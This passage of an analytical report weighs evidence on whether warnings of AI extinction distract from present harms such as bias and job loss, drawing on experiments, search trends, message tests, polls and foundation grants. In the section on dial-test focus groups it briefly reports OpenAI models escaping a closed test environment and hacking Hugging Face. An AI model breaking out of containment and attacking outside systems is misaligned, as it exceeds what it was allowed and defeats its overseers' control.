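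Study 3 found a small rise in rated impact, whereas Study 2 had found a fall. But Study 3 had no British participants, and everyone rated all the statements instead of one per category. The main text of the paper doesn't separate British from American answers in Study 2, so the fall might have come mostly from British participants.

Chance could also explain the difference between the two studies, but their estimates are 0.53 points apart. If the true effect were the same in both, a gap that wide would occur only about one time in a hundred. (This figure and the intervals below were calculated from the published changes and P values and do not appear in the paper.) That calculation makes the gap look slightly more surprising than it is, because the Study 2 result drew attention for being unusual. A plain average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16 points, with a 95% interval from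 roughly −0.36 to +0.05. This suggests that a modest reduction in perceived impact remains possible, though averaging two studies with different designs is a rough method.

### How large an effect the results exclude

Failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. An experiment with twenty participants would miss most real effects because differences between individuals would obscure them. A null result is therefore most informative when the data rule out all but a small drop in concern.

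For the impact rating in Study 3, the answer follows from the change of +0.11 and its raw P value of 0.45. A P value of 0.45 means that the change lies about 0.76 standard errors from zero, where the standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. The standard error is therefore about 0.11 ÷ 0.76, or 0.146. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate gives an approximate 95% confidence interval:

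0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 = −0.18 to +0.40

The same method gives ranges of about −0.18 to +0.32 for likelihood in Study 3 and about −0.11 to +0.39 for capability on the ten-point scale. Study 3 therefore rules out a fall in impact as large as Study 2's, at least for Americans like those in the sample, but it doesn't rule out a fall of a tenth of a point.

A change of a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale may still matter, because the headlines' direct effects were small too. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by only 0.31 points. A fall of 0.18 points in the rated impact of present harms would be more than half that size, although the two ratings measure different things. If years of warnings raised people's fear of extinction much more than five headlines did, any side effect might also be larger.

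To show that an effect is negligible, researchers can use an equivalence test. They decide beforehand on the smallest change that would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If only a fall would matter, they need to check only the lower end. Study 3's impact result would pass with a limit of 0.2 points and fail with a limit of 0.1. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many participants.

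The capability ratings are stronger evidence against distraction. For Study 1, the interval runs from about +0.05 to +0.31 at its widest, so a fall in the ratings is unlikely. Together, the three studies make it hard to believe that a few extinction headlines persuade people that AI can't discriminate or destroy jobs. They are weaker evidence on whether the headlines make those harms seem less important.

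### Whether people worry more about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about present harms than about existential ones. In Study 3, participants rated AI as less capable of causing existential harm, and less likely to cause it, than present harm. In a University of Zurich news release about the experiments, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi described participants as "much more worried" about present risks.

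A post on the forum LessWrong, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, welcomes the paper but disputes this reading. It points out that people can consider an outcome less likely without being less concerned about it. Harms that are already happening are certain, so even someone very worried about extinction must rate it as less likely. The objection is sound, because none of the three questions asks people how worried they are. A homeowner, for example, can fear a fire more than a dripping tap while knowing that the drip is more likely.

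More surprisingly, participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms and even of AI's benefits. This is hard to understand if they took the existential statements literally, since a catastrophe for humanity would include most of the damage that present harms do and much more. They may have used the ten-point scale to rate whether something is "a big deal", which most of the items are. If such different outcomes score alike, the scale may also miss changes in how people rank them.

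### Bias and job loss in a single measure

The paper lists biases, misinformation and job losses among the risks that worried people most. But in the main text, Hoes and Gilardi report how extinction headlines affected concern about present harms only as a group. They use a factor analysis, a method that finds which answers tend to rise and fall together, to justify separating these harms from existential risks.

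A combined result can hide opposite changes. If the headlines lowered the rating for bias by 0.3 points and raised the rating for job loss by the same amount, the average would not change. This is plausible because a story about machines that outperform people at nearly everything may well make readers worry about jobs, but it gives them no similar reason to think about a bank's biased loan software. Critics such as Buolamwini, who object on behalf of people whom existing systems misjudge, would want to see the result for bias separately.

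The researchers measured more than the ratings. Across the studies they recorded 19 outcomes, including how participants ranked risks, whether they would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, and whether they favoured particular AI policies. Study 1 also asked about the importance of other societal issues. The main text gives no results for any of these, although several bear more directly on the dispute than the ratings do. In a ranking, for instance, extinction can move up only if another risk moves down.

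### Five headlines, read once

Participants saw the warnings once and answered questions about AI in the same survey. People who followed the news in 2023 saw them for months, from prominent scientists and company heads. Repetition might strengthen a small effect, or people might get used to the warnings and stop reacting.

A survey also removes the competition for attention that the critics describe, because it shows every participant a statement about present harms. Outside a survey, someone who has read an article about extinction may stop reading before reaching one about wrongful arrests, yet express as much concern about wrongful arrests as before if a researcher asked. Ratings like those Hoes and Gilardi collected would not detect that loss of attention, just as surveys of worry about climate change did not detect the loss of attention to it during the pandemic.

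Participants also didn't have to prioritize among the risks they rated. A person can give bias, job loss and extinction ten out of ten each, whereas a legislature with time for only one bill has to choose which to address.

Another problem is that the control group read no headlines, so any change in the extinction group could come from reading about AI in general rather than about extinction. A control group that read about new smartphones, or neutral news about AI, would help separate these effects. To measure the effect of replacing a story about bias with one about extinction, researchers would compare the extinction group with the group that read about present harms.

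The effect of a warning may also depend on its wording. Swoboda and colleagues conceded that playing down current harms could contribute to distraction. A headline about extinction need not do that, but a company head would by telling a parliamentary committee that biased software is a minor matter next to rogue superintelligence.

Prolific's users are not a cross-section of the public, even when researchers balance them for ideology and gender. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but other people might react differently. People who take paid surveys online may, for example, already know more about AI than average, which would make headlines less likely to change their minds.

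All the fieldwork also took place in the first half of 2024, when most readers knew about losing control of AI only from films and speculation. A warning that cites a real incident might frighten people more, and it might also blur the distinction participants drew between present and existential harms. Nobody can tell from these data which effect would be larger.

### How readers received the result

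The LessWrong post calls the finding "rather definitive" and argues that explaining one frightening thing about AI will seldom make another seem less frightening. It also claims that the extinction headlines clearly increased concern about present harms. The table supports only the weaker claim that one rating rose in Study 1, and the later studies did not confirm that increase after adjustment.

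The post quotes Arvind Narayanan, who argued with two co-authors in 2023 that avoiding extinction was not an urgent priority. Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year before the paper appeared. He distinguished distraction in individual opinion, which the paper studies, from distraction among the coalitions that lobby for policy. He thought that neither had occurred, and that campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate. The experiments neither support nor undermine his view of the coalitions, which is an informed judgement about politics.

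Two comments under the post identify gaps. One commenter suspects that the result holds for people with a superficial interest in AI, but has seen committed members of each camp dismiss the other's concerns. Those committed people write the grant proposals and brief the legislators, so their reactions could matter more than the average participant's. Another commenter points out that the paper doesn't establish that concern about present harms leaves concern about extinction intact. Richards and colleagues would predict that it does, because they believe that attention to extinction distracts from known harms but not the reverse. The experiments could test this, since one group read only about present harms and then rated existential risks. Hoes and Gilardi plot the average ratings for every group in Study 3, but their main text discusses only the effects of the extinction headlines.

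Hoes described the result cautiously in the University of Zurich release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) treat the finding as evidence against a simple form of distraction, in which warnings make individuals less concerned about present harms. They leave open whether warnings affect the public agenda, funding and regulators' attention.

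### Experiments that came close

No other team appears to have published a replication by October 2026. Several newer studies measure reactions to talk of AI risk, but each one either leaves out a warning about catastrophe or doesn't ask about other harms.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested a far stronger warning than five headlines. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes answering arguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys before and after the event.

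Participants' average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. They were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares conclude that direct engagement has the greatest effect on newcomers, which would help researchers choose participants for a test of whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms.

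The surveys didn't ask about bias, jobs or any other present harm, so they can't show whether concern about those harms rose or fell. There was also no control group, and people who had just heard Soares argue that AI could kill everyone may have felt some pressure to agree. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with that title, and Soares co-wrote the study. The question about priorities didn't require respondents to rank AI against anything else. It repeated the 2023 extinction statement, which puts AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, and 93% agreed with it before the talk.

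Framing experiments have a related difficulty. A researcher might show one group an article about AI's benefits and another an article about its dangers, then ask both about jobs. If the article on dangers mentions unemployment, any increase in concern about jobs could be a response to that passage. To test whether a warning has a side effect on concern about a particular harm, the researcher has to leave that harm out of the warning.

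*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) measures the right pair of outcomes, the same people's views on loss of human control and on AI replacing workers. But its participants read material that varied in how human it made AI sound, not in whether it warned of catastrophe. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an experiment with 635 Chinese adults who saw messages about AI risk attributed to scientists, governments, AI companies or other sources. It measured trust, credibility and fear of AI in general. General fear could rise while concern about discrimination fell, so separate questions about each harm would still be needed.

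### An experiment that forces a choice

Risks can rank differently when people choose among them than when they rate each one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, used both methods on 24 risks. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth when experts picked the three areas that concerned them most, but twentieth by severity. Part of the difference may come from who answered, because experts rated severity only for risks within their own field but chose their three concerns from the full list. People can also be concerned about a risk for reasons other than its severity. Even so, an experiment that collects only ratings could miss a change in priorities.

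Researchers could force a choice by giving participants a fixed budget of time. They would randomly assign people to read about extinction, about biased hiring software, or about a technology unrelated to AI. Everyone would then divide 100 hours of a parliamentary committee's time between present harms from AI, catastrophic risk from AI, and other subjects such as migration and health care. Without that last category, any extra time for catastrophic risk would have to come from present harms, so the design would guarantee the trade-off it was meant to test.

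Suppose the people who read about the unrelated technology give present harms 30 hours and catastrophic risk 10. The table shows two possible results among those who read about extinction.

| | Present harms | Catastrophic risk | Other subjects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Read about unrelated technology | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Read about extinction, no crowding out | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Read about extinction, crowding out | 22 | 20 | 58 |

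Catastrophic risk gains ten hours in both cases. In the first, all ten come from topics outside AI, such as migration and health care, and present harms lose none. In the second, eight come from present harms. The share of AI time that goes to present harms falls in both cases, from 75% to 60% in the first and to 52% in the second, so we need the hours to tell whether present harms lost any time.

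Asking people to choose between whole laws would be closer to politics. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents to choose between packages of AI regulation that differed in whether they favoured safety or innovation, who did the regulating, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents who saw AI as a greater risk preferred safety more strongly. But they already held those opinions, so the comparison doesn't show what a warning would do, and "safety" could refer to hiring software or rogue AI. A researcher could adapt the method by varying whether each package required audits for bias, help for displaced workers and tests of the most capable models. If people who had read about extinction gave less weight to bias audits than people who had not, the warnings would have lowered the political value of those audits.

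Participants could also read warnings every week for two months, then make the choice again a month after the last warning. Having them divide a real donation between charities would help, since their preferences would then cost them a little. Concern alone is a poor guide to action, as Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, saying that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation.

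The most informative participants would be newspaper editors, foundation staff and legislative aides, because their jobs involve dividing limited space, money and time. There are few of them and they are hard to recruit, so the estimates would be much less precise than those from 10,800 Prolific users. An experiment with a few hundred aides could detect a large shift in how they divide committee time but would probably miss a small one.

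## Searches, news coverage and campaign messages

Records of searches and news coverage could show a loss of attention that the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments would miss. But the cause of any change is much harder to establish, because there is no control group of people who didn't hear about the risk of human extinction from AI in 2023.

### Google searches around the 2023 warnings

The most direct attempt to measure crowding out is the 2023 search analysis by Grunewald that Swoboda and colleagues cited. Grunewald works in AI governance and feels closer to people who worry about existential risk than to those who focus on present harms. He used Google data since January 2022 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected searches for particular harms, for critics such as Emily Bender, and for organisations such as Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League.

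His causal model assumes that general interest in AI affects both searches about existential risk and searches about, say, algorithmic bias. Interest in existential risk may then have an effect of its own on searches about bias. In a simple form:

B = β × X + γ × A + other causes

B is search interest in bias, X is search interest in existential risk, and A is search interest in AI in general. Each is measured in standard deviations, the typical size of a series' swings around its average. γ is the effect of A on B. β is the disputed effect of X on B, which would be negative if there were crowding out and positive if there were crowding in. The estimate of β is right only if the other causes of B are unrelated to the other causes of X.

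| Search topic | Estimated effect (β) | 95% interval | Change after the warnings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

The last column compares searches after the spring of 2023 with searches between ChatGPT's release and the warnings.

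Grunewald estimated effects for 14 topics, and ten of the intervals, including the one for bias, contain zero. For the other four, interest in existential risk apparently raised searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League and lowered searches for copyright and AI ethics. These effects are modest. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would move a topic from its median to about its 62nd percentile.

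Grunewald names copyright as the only harm that may have lost attention, but the interval for AI ethics also lies entirely below zero. Searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations after the warnings, but by the model's estimate they would have risen further without the warnings. Many people who search for copyright have no interest in AI, so the estimate may reflect something other than the warnings.

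General interest in AI is the main threat to all these estimates. The model adjusts for it only as far as the search data capture it. If a new chatbot made people curious about AI, they might look up both extinction and bias in the same week without typing a general term such as "artificial intelligence". The estimate would then include the extra searches about bias as an effect of interest in extinction, which would push β upwards and could hide real crowding out. Grunewald concedes that the model leaves out some common causes and calls the evidence weak.

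His own check on the model gives another reason for caution. Interest in existential risk should raise searches for well-known people who warn about it, and it does for Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky. But although Yudkowsky wrote a widely discussed article in *Time* that spring calling for AI development to be shut down, his estimate is only 0.1, a quarter of Bender's. The estimate for the safety researcher Paul Christiano is slightly negative. If the model barely detects a link between interest in extinction and searches for Yudkowsky, it could easily miss an effect of that interest on searches about bias.

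Grunewald also found that critics who focus on present harms gained Twitter followers faster during and after the burst of extinction coverage than before it, and that the counts for Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan jumped around that time. This fits the idea that coverage of extinction gives these critics a platform. It's less clear that it drew more attention to harms such as wrongful arrests, since someone may follow Whittaker for her arguments with Geoffrey Hinton.

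Trippenbach and colleagues extended the search record into 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a boy named Adam Raine. A present harm therefore drew public attention and raised interest in regulation after more than two years of warnings about extinction. This counts against the view that the warnings had used up the public's attention, although it doesn't show how searches about bias or surveillance would have developed without them. Google also reports searches relative to the busiest point on a chart, so one large spike can make earlier interest look negligible. Trippenbach and colleagues describe search data as volatile and a limited guide to lasting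 concern.

### Themes in news coverage

Newspapers may have covered extinction even though search interest in it was low. Roe and Perkins (2023) sorted 671 British headlines about AI, published between January and May 2023, by their main theme, and found that warnings of danger were the most common. The study measured each theme's share of headlines, not the total amount of coverage. The danger category also includes warnings about things other than extinction, and the sample ends just as the extinction statement appeared.

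*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) is a much larger study that also covers the following year. It analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts. The software places words used in similar ways close together in a space with many dimensions, then looks for clusters that can serve as topics. It kept only the text within two sentences of a term such as "artificial intelligence" or "chatbot", so that a long article about the economy would not count as one about AI.

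Bias and job replacement were topics in both the newspapers and the tweets. Existential risk was a topic on Twitter, with "wipe_out", "singularity" and "utopia" among its closest words. The nearest equivalent in the newspapers was a topic on campaigns about existential risk, whose closest words included "doomsday" but also "campaign_to_stop" and "autonomous_weapons". The last two suggest the movement to ban killer robots, which many people who dismiss the risk of extinction support. A rise in that topic could therefore come from reports about battlefield drones, and anyone using it to measure talk of extinction would have to separate out the coverage of weapons.

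Anthis and colleagues track how prevalent their topics were over time, but they set out to describe how people make sense of AI and did not test whether one topic displaced another. If prevalence means a proportion of all AI text, it too measures each topic's share and not how much was written about it. The tweet collection also stops on 20 April 2023, because Twitter closed researchers' access to its data, so it includes the first month of reaction to the pause letter but none of the reaction to Hinton's resignation or the extinction statement.

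Both studies can show what was in the news about AI, but not what editors would have run in place of stories about catastrophe. A better test would be to count stories on discrimination, job loss and deepfakes in the same newspapers every week, and check whether the count dropped in weeks when a warning about extinction made the front page. Researchers could also compare newspapers with small and large technology desks, since any crowding out should be worse where the desk is small.

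### Which messages make people act

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short campaign messages on 1,063 people in the United States. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling.

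Jobs ranked first among the themes and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth. A message's theme mattered more than its style, so a better-written warning about extinction would probably not have closed the gap.

The method makes people choose between messages, which the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not. But because every question has one winner and one loser, it only produces a ranking, and some theme must finish last even if all 18 messages would have led people to sign a petition. The researchers wanted to know what would make people act, but they recorded only which messages people preferred. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the danger to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

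Messages about catastrophic risk did better than the headline result suggests. An attack with AI-designed weapons could cause mass death, and messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality, mental health and existential risk. They appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People seem to care about large-scale death even though they find messages about extinction unpersuasive. None of the six themes tested covered algorithmic discrimination, the harm that critics such as Buolamwini care about most.

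Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for limits on AI risk. Their co-authors come from the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They believe the existential danger is real, but they recommend campaigning on jobs and children because the resulting laws, such as mandatory safety tests and independent audits, could also guard against catastrophe. Their result suits this strategy, though it is unwelcome to people who campaign on extinction.

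Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments about AI in a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Transcend's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*, written from inside the lab, reports that environmental damage did most to make people willing to act and that extinction came last. On the lab's index, environmental damage reportedly scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety.

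The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the lab scored the other arguments relative to its strongest one. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act, and the real gap between extinction and the environment could be wide or fairly narrow. More than a quarter of participants reportedly signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which is better evidence of action than a stated preference. If each person read one argument and the groups were equal, each argument had about 315 readers. The margin of error on a signing rate of 25% would then be about five percentage points, which is large enough to change the order of arguments with similar scores.

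Job loss ranked first in the American test and well behind in the British one. The countries and the measures differ, but the list of options also matters, since Trippenbach and colleagues offered no message about the environment. The public may appear to care most about jobs only because nobody asked about water and electricity.

The lab's findings go against some of its interests and fit others. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund proposal to fund research of this kind, the lab's director promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. An article from the lab in Waging Nonviolence (2025) described earlier campaigns on specific harms, such as face recognition, as scattered and too narrow to address AI's larger risks. A group with those aims would not hope to find extinction in last place, so that result is more credible. However, the lab's founder worked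 extensively with the climate movement Extinction Rebellion, and the lab's recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, so the environment's first place deserves closer scrutiny. The lab reportedly registered its plan in advance, which would have limited its freedom to choose a flattering analysis.

In a small test, Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, gave people educational material about catastrophic risks, which they read for an average of three minutes. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about those risks and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Like the audience at Soares's Harvard talk, they may have felt some pressure to agree. Their responses are compatible with both earlier results, because a message can persuade people and still rank last when compared with others, as extinction was in the other tests but not in Wilson's.

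### A warning that begins with present harms

The newest tests combined the two kinds of risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down while they listen, so researchers can see which passages gain or lose their support.

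The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as its argument for taking catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August round, details emerged about OpenAI models escaping a closed test environment and hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers replaced the executives' warnings with that story. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them.

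The most successful script started with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then told the Hugging Face story, and only then raised catastrophe and asked for regulation. Engagious had expected listeners to need familiar problems before they would believe in unfamiliar ones. Campaigners who follow this order open every speech with present harms, so their talk of catastrophe appears to bring those harms more attention. Critics may still object that the harms are mentioned only to prepare listeners for the argument about catastrophe. Of the policies at the end of the script, only greater local control over data centres and the freedom for states to pass their own laws would clearly help someone with a present complaint. A worker rejected by hiring software would get little from the rest, which included safety tests, incident reports, a "kill switch" and controls on chip exports.

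These results are suggestive at best. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants, any scores, or a sponsor, although the stated purpose was to find a persuasive case for safety rules. Either of two other changes in the August script could have made listeners more receptive. The script added an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Participants supported the proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the frightening part of the script may not have been needed to win their support.

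### Whether an unpopular message can displace anything

The poor scores of extinction campaigns offer some support to their defenders. If hardly anyone joins a march or signs a petition because of a warning about extinction, the warning can't have taken many supporters away from campaigns on bias or surveillance. The organisations are also small. PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, wrote in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that its money would run out in October 2026.

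A critic can use the same scores to argue that the weaker a message about catastrophe is, the more is wasted when it displaces one about present harms. Suppose a television programme reaches 10,000 viewers and has time for one guest on AI. A campaigner against intrusive data centres would persuade 500 viewers to write to their representatives, and a campaigner against extinction would persuade 70. If the producer picks the second guest, the campaign against present harms loses 500 letters and the campaign against catastrophic risk gains only 70.

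The critics' argument depends on what would otherwise have received the attention. PauseAI's volunteers would probably not campaign about hiring software if they gave up on extinction, so their leaflets take nothing away from work on present harms. But front-page coverage of extinction can displace other stories, because editors choose what to run. Trippenbach and colleagues judge the 2023 extinction statement to be the most successful effort of its kind at capturing media attention, yet find little evidence that it made people more interested in regulation. Critics worry about just this kind of prominent coverage that mobilises almost nobody. On balance, the message tests make it unlikely that extinction campaigns have taken many supporters from other causes, but they don't settle whether the campaigns have taken media coverage from those causes.

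Public opinion may also be the wrong place to look for displacement, because low scores among ordinary respondents don't measure it among policymakers. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes an AI safety movement that has worked mostly behind the scenes, through jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks. An argument that doesn't persuade the public can still persuade a minister, whose time is scarcer than a voter's.

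People who campaign on present harms have reached a similar conclusion about abstract messages. An organiser quoted in AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* wants people to see AI as something that affects their material lives, not as "this abstract tech thing over there". If both camps act on these conclusions, they will compete for the same audience with the same stories about jobs, children and electricity bills. Discrimination could then lose attention to other present harms, even if talk of extinction played no part.

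### Which AI risks worry people most

A good opinion poll could test whether the public's priorities have changed, but no national poll from 2026 appears to have asked people to rank catastrophic risk against bias, job loss and deepfakes. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes closest to measuring concern about loss of control. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026, and 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. The question combines two claims and doesn't rank this risk against others.

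The same poll shows how easily one policy can cover both kinds of risk. When voters had to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them without AI rules, 57% chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative included safety requirements, protections against extreme risks and help for workers such as retraining. Because voters were offered these measures as a package, we can't tell which of them reduced support for the ban.

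Other recent polls suggest that the harms people act on are those that could affect them directly. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of 2,055 British adults surveyed in June 2026 said they deliberately limit their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security concerns. Transcend cites an American poll in which 71% opposed having a data centre nearby, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. Opponents of data centres most often gave environmental reasons. Neither poll compares these worries with fear of extinction, which people have few ways to act on in daily life.

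The best available ranking is a year older and comes from a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, reported by Trippenbach and colleagues. Sixty per cent worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. As an important problem, AI as a whole ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Attention to AI could therefore grow a lot by drawing from other subjects.

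There is little polling on whether people who fear catastrophe are also more worried about present harms. The Seismic survey divided respondents into 20 groups with similar attitudes. One group, which Seismic calls World Guardians, worries about AI in warfare, job loss, deepfakes, scams and the replacement of human relationships, and worries more than the average respondent about climate change. This is weak evidence that concern spreads from one risk to another, because Seismic singled the group out partly for its unusual concern about AI, which would itself produce a long list of worries. Some people may also worry about everything because they are anxious by temperament, not because one worry leads to another. Pollsters could learn more by questioning the same people repeatedly, to see whether those who become more afraid of extinction become more or less concerned about bias.

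## Funding and public institutions

Crowding out is more plausible in budgets than in opinions. An agency with a fixed staff has to take an engineer off one test to put her on another, and a two-day summit can fit only a limited number of sessions. These limits hold only in the short run, because next year's budget can grow, possibly in response to a warning about catastrophe.

The clearest evidence of crowding out would be a funder or agency that moved money or staff from present harms to catastrophic risk because of warnings about catastrophe. A cut to work on present harms, or new spending on catastrophic risk, is not enough by itself. A foundation might cut its work on bias because its endowment had shrunk, and a government might pay for an office on dangerous models with money it would otherwise have spent on roads.

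### Grants before and after spring 2023

Several of the best-known groups working on present AI harms depend on the Ford and MacArthur Foundations for funding. These groups include Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where Alex Hanna works, and AI for the People, a nonprofit that publicises the harm technology does to Black people. If the warnings of spring 2023 had shifted these foundations' priorities towards extinction risk, their later grants to the three groups should have been smaller or less frequent.

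The table shows grants to two of them. The figures come from the foundations' own records, including Ford Foundation's *General Support* and MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*. The last column shows each grant's amount divided by its length.

| Recipient | Funder | Approved | Amount | Length | Per year |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | June 2019 | $212,000 | 1 year | $212,000 |
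| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | April 2020 | $121,330 | 1 year | $121,000 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | May 2021 | $570,000 | 5 years | $114,000 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | MacArthur Foundation | 2023 | $250,000 | 1 year | $250,000 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | August 2023 | $1,330,000 | 3 years | $443,000 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | October 2025 | $710,144 | 2 years | $355,000 |
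| DAIR | Ford Foundation | 2021 | $1,000,000 | 3 years | $333,000 |
| DAIR | MacArthur Foundation | 2021 | $1,000,000 | 2 years | $500,000 |
| DAIR | Ford Foundation | August 2023 | $1,100,000 | 2 years | $550,000 |
| DAIR | Ford Foundation | April 2025 | $1,250,000 | 21 months | $714,000 |
| DAIR | MacArthur Foundation | 2025 | $800,000 | 22 months | $436,000 |

Just before the warnings, Ford was paying the Algorithmic Justice League about $114,000 a year through a five-year grant made in 2021. That grant had almost three years left when the August 2023 grant raised the total to about $557,000 a year. Both had expired by July 2026, leaving only the 2025 grant, which pays about $355,000 a year, three times the level before the warnings. The League also received $400,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation in 2023.

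Ford's support for DAIR rose too, and in July 2025 it added $1 million for a DAIR project with African language-technology companies. That project builds services and does not investigate harms, so it is not in the table. MacArthur's yearly support for DAIR was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2021.

AI for the People has the weakest funding record of the three. Ford gave it $300,000 in 2021. The MacArthur Foundation lists three grants totaling $570,000. The largest, $350,000 over two years, dates from 2023, and the foundation lists none after that.

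On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million, with no timetable, for work on AI's present harms. The date suggests that a summit about catastrophe gave them a good opportunity to draw attention to those harms, which would be the opposite of crowding out. But a pledge of this kind can include money the foundations already planned to spend.

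None of this looks like displacement, but it is weak evidence that catastrophe talk doesn't draw funding away from present harms. Ford and MacArthur had funded work on discrimination for years and were among the foundations least likely to abandon it. The recipients were also well known, and the argument over extinction made some of their leaders better known. A small group that audits benefits software in one city could have lost its funding without appearing in records like these. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided on the August 2023 awards before the warnings could affect them.

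The MacArthur Foundation has changed how it describes its aims. The earlier version, *Our Strategy*, puts equity, justice and historically marginalised people at the centre of its technology grants. *Technology in the Public Interest* still mentions equity and human rights, but lists AI, national security and geopolitics as a current priority for exploratory work. However, geopolitics is a very different concern from human extinction, and a change of wording may not mean a change in grants.

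### How much money each field receives

The main funders of AI safety gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Both totals are partly estimated and count some money twice, because a few funders give through one another. Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient gave about $400 million of the 2025 total and may give $1 billion in 2026.

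Nobody seems to have compiled a similar total for present harms. The best available comparison is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, that in October 2025 promised $500 million over five years. If spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, so AI safety would have received more than five times as much in 2025 and about eighteen times as much in 2026.

These ratios are crude. The Humanity AI figure leaves out other funders of work on present harms. It also covers more than harms, since the MacArthur Foundation lists the initiative's priorities as democracy, education, culture, work and security. Much of the $500 million will pass through the ten foundations' separate programmes, so it is hard to tell how much is new. The shared fund has started slowly. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports $8 million for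 12 organisations and $10 million set aside for an open call. Humanity AI (2026) opened that call in September for projects on education, work and culture, and a study of biased policing software would have been hard to fit under any of those headings.

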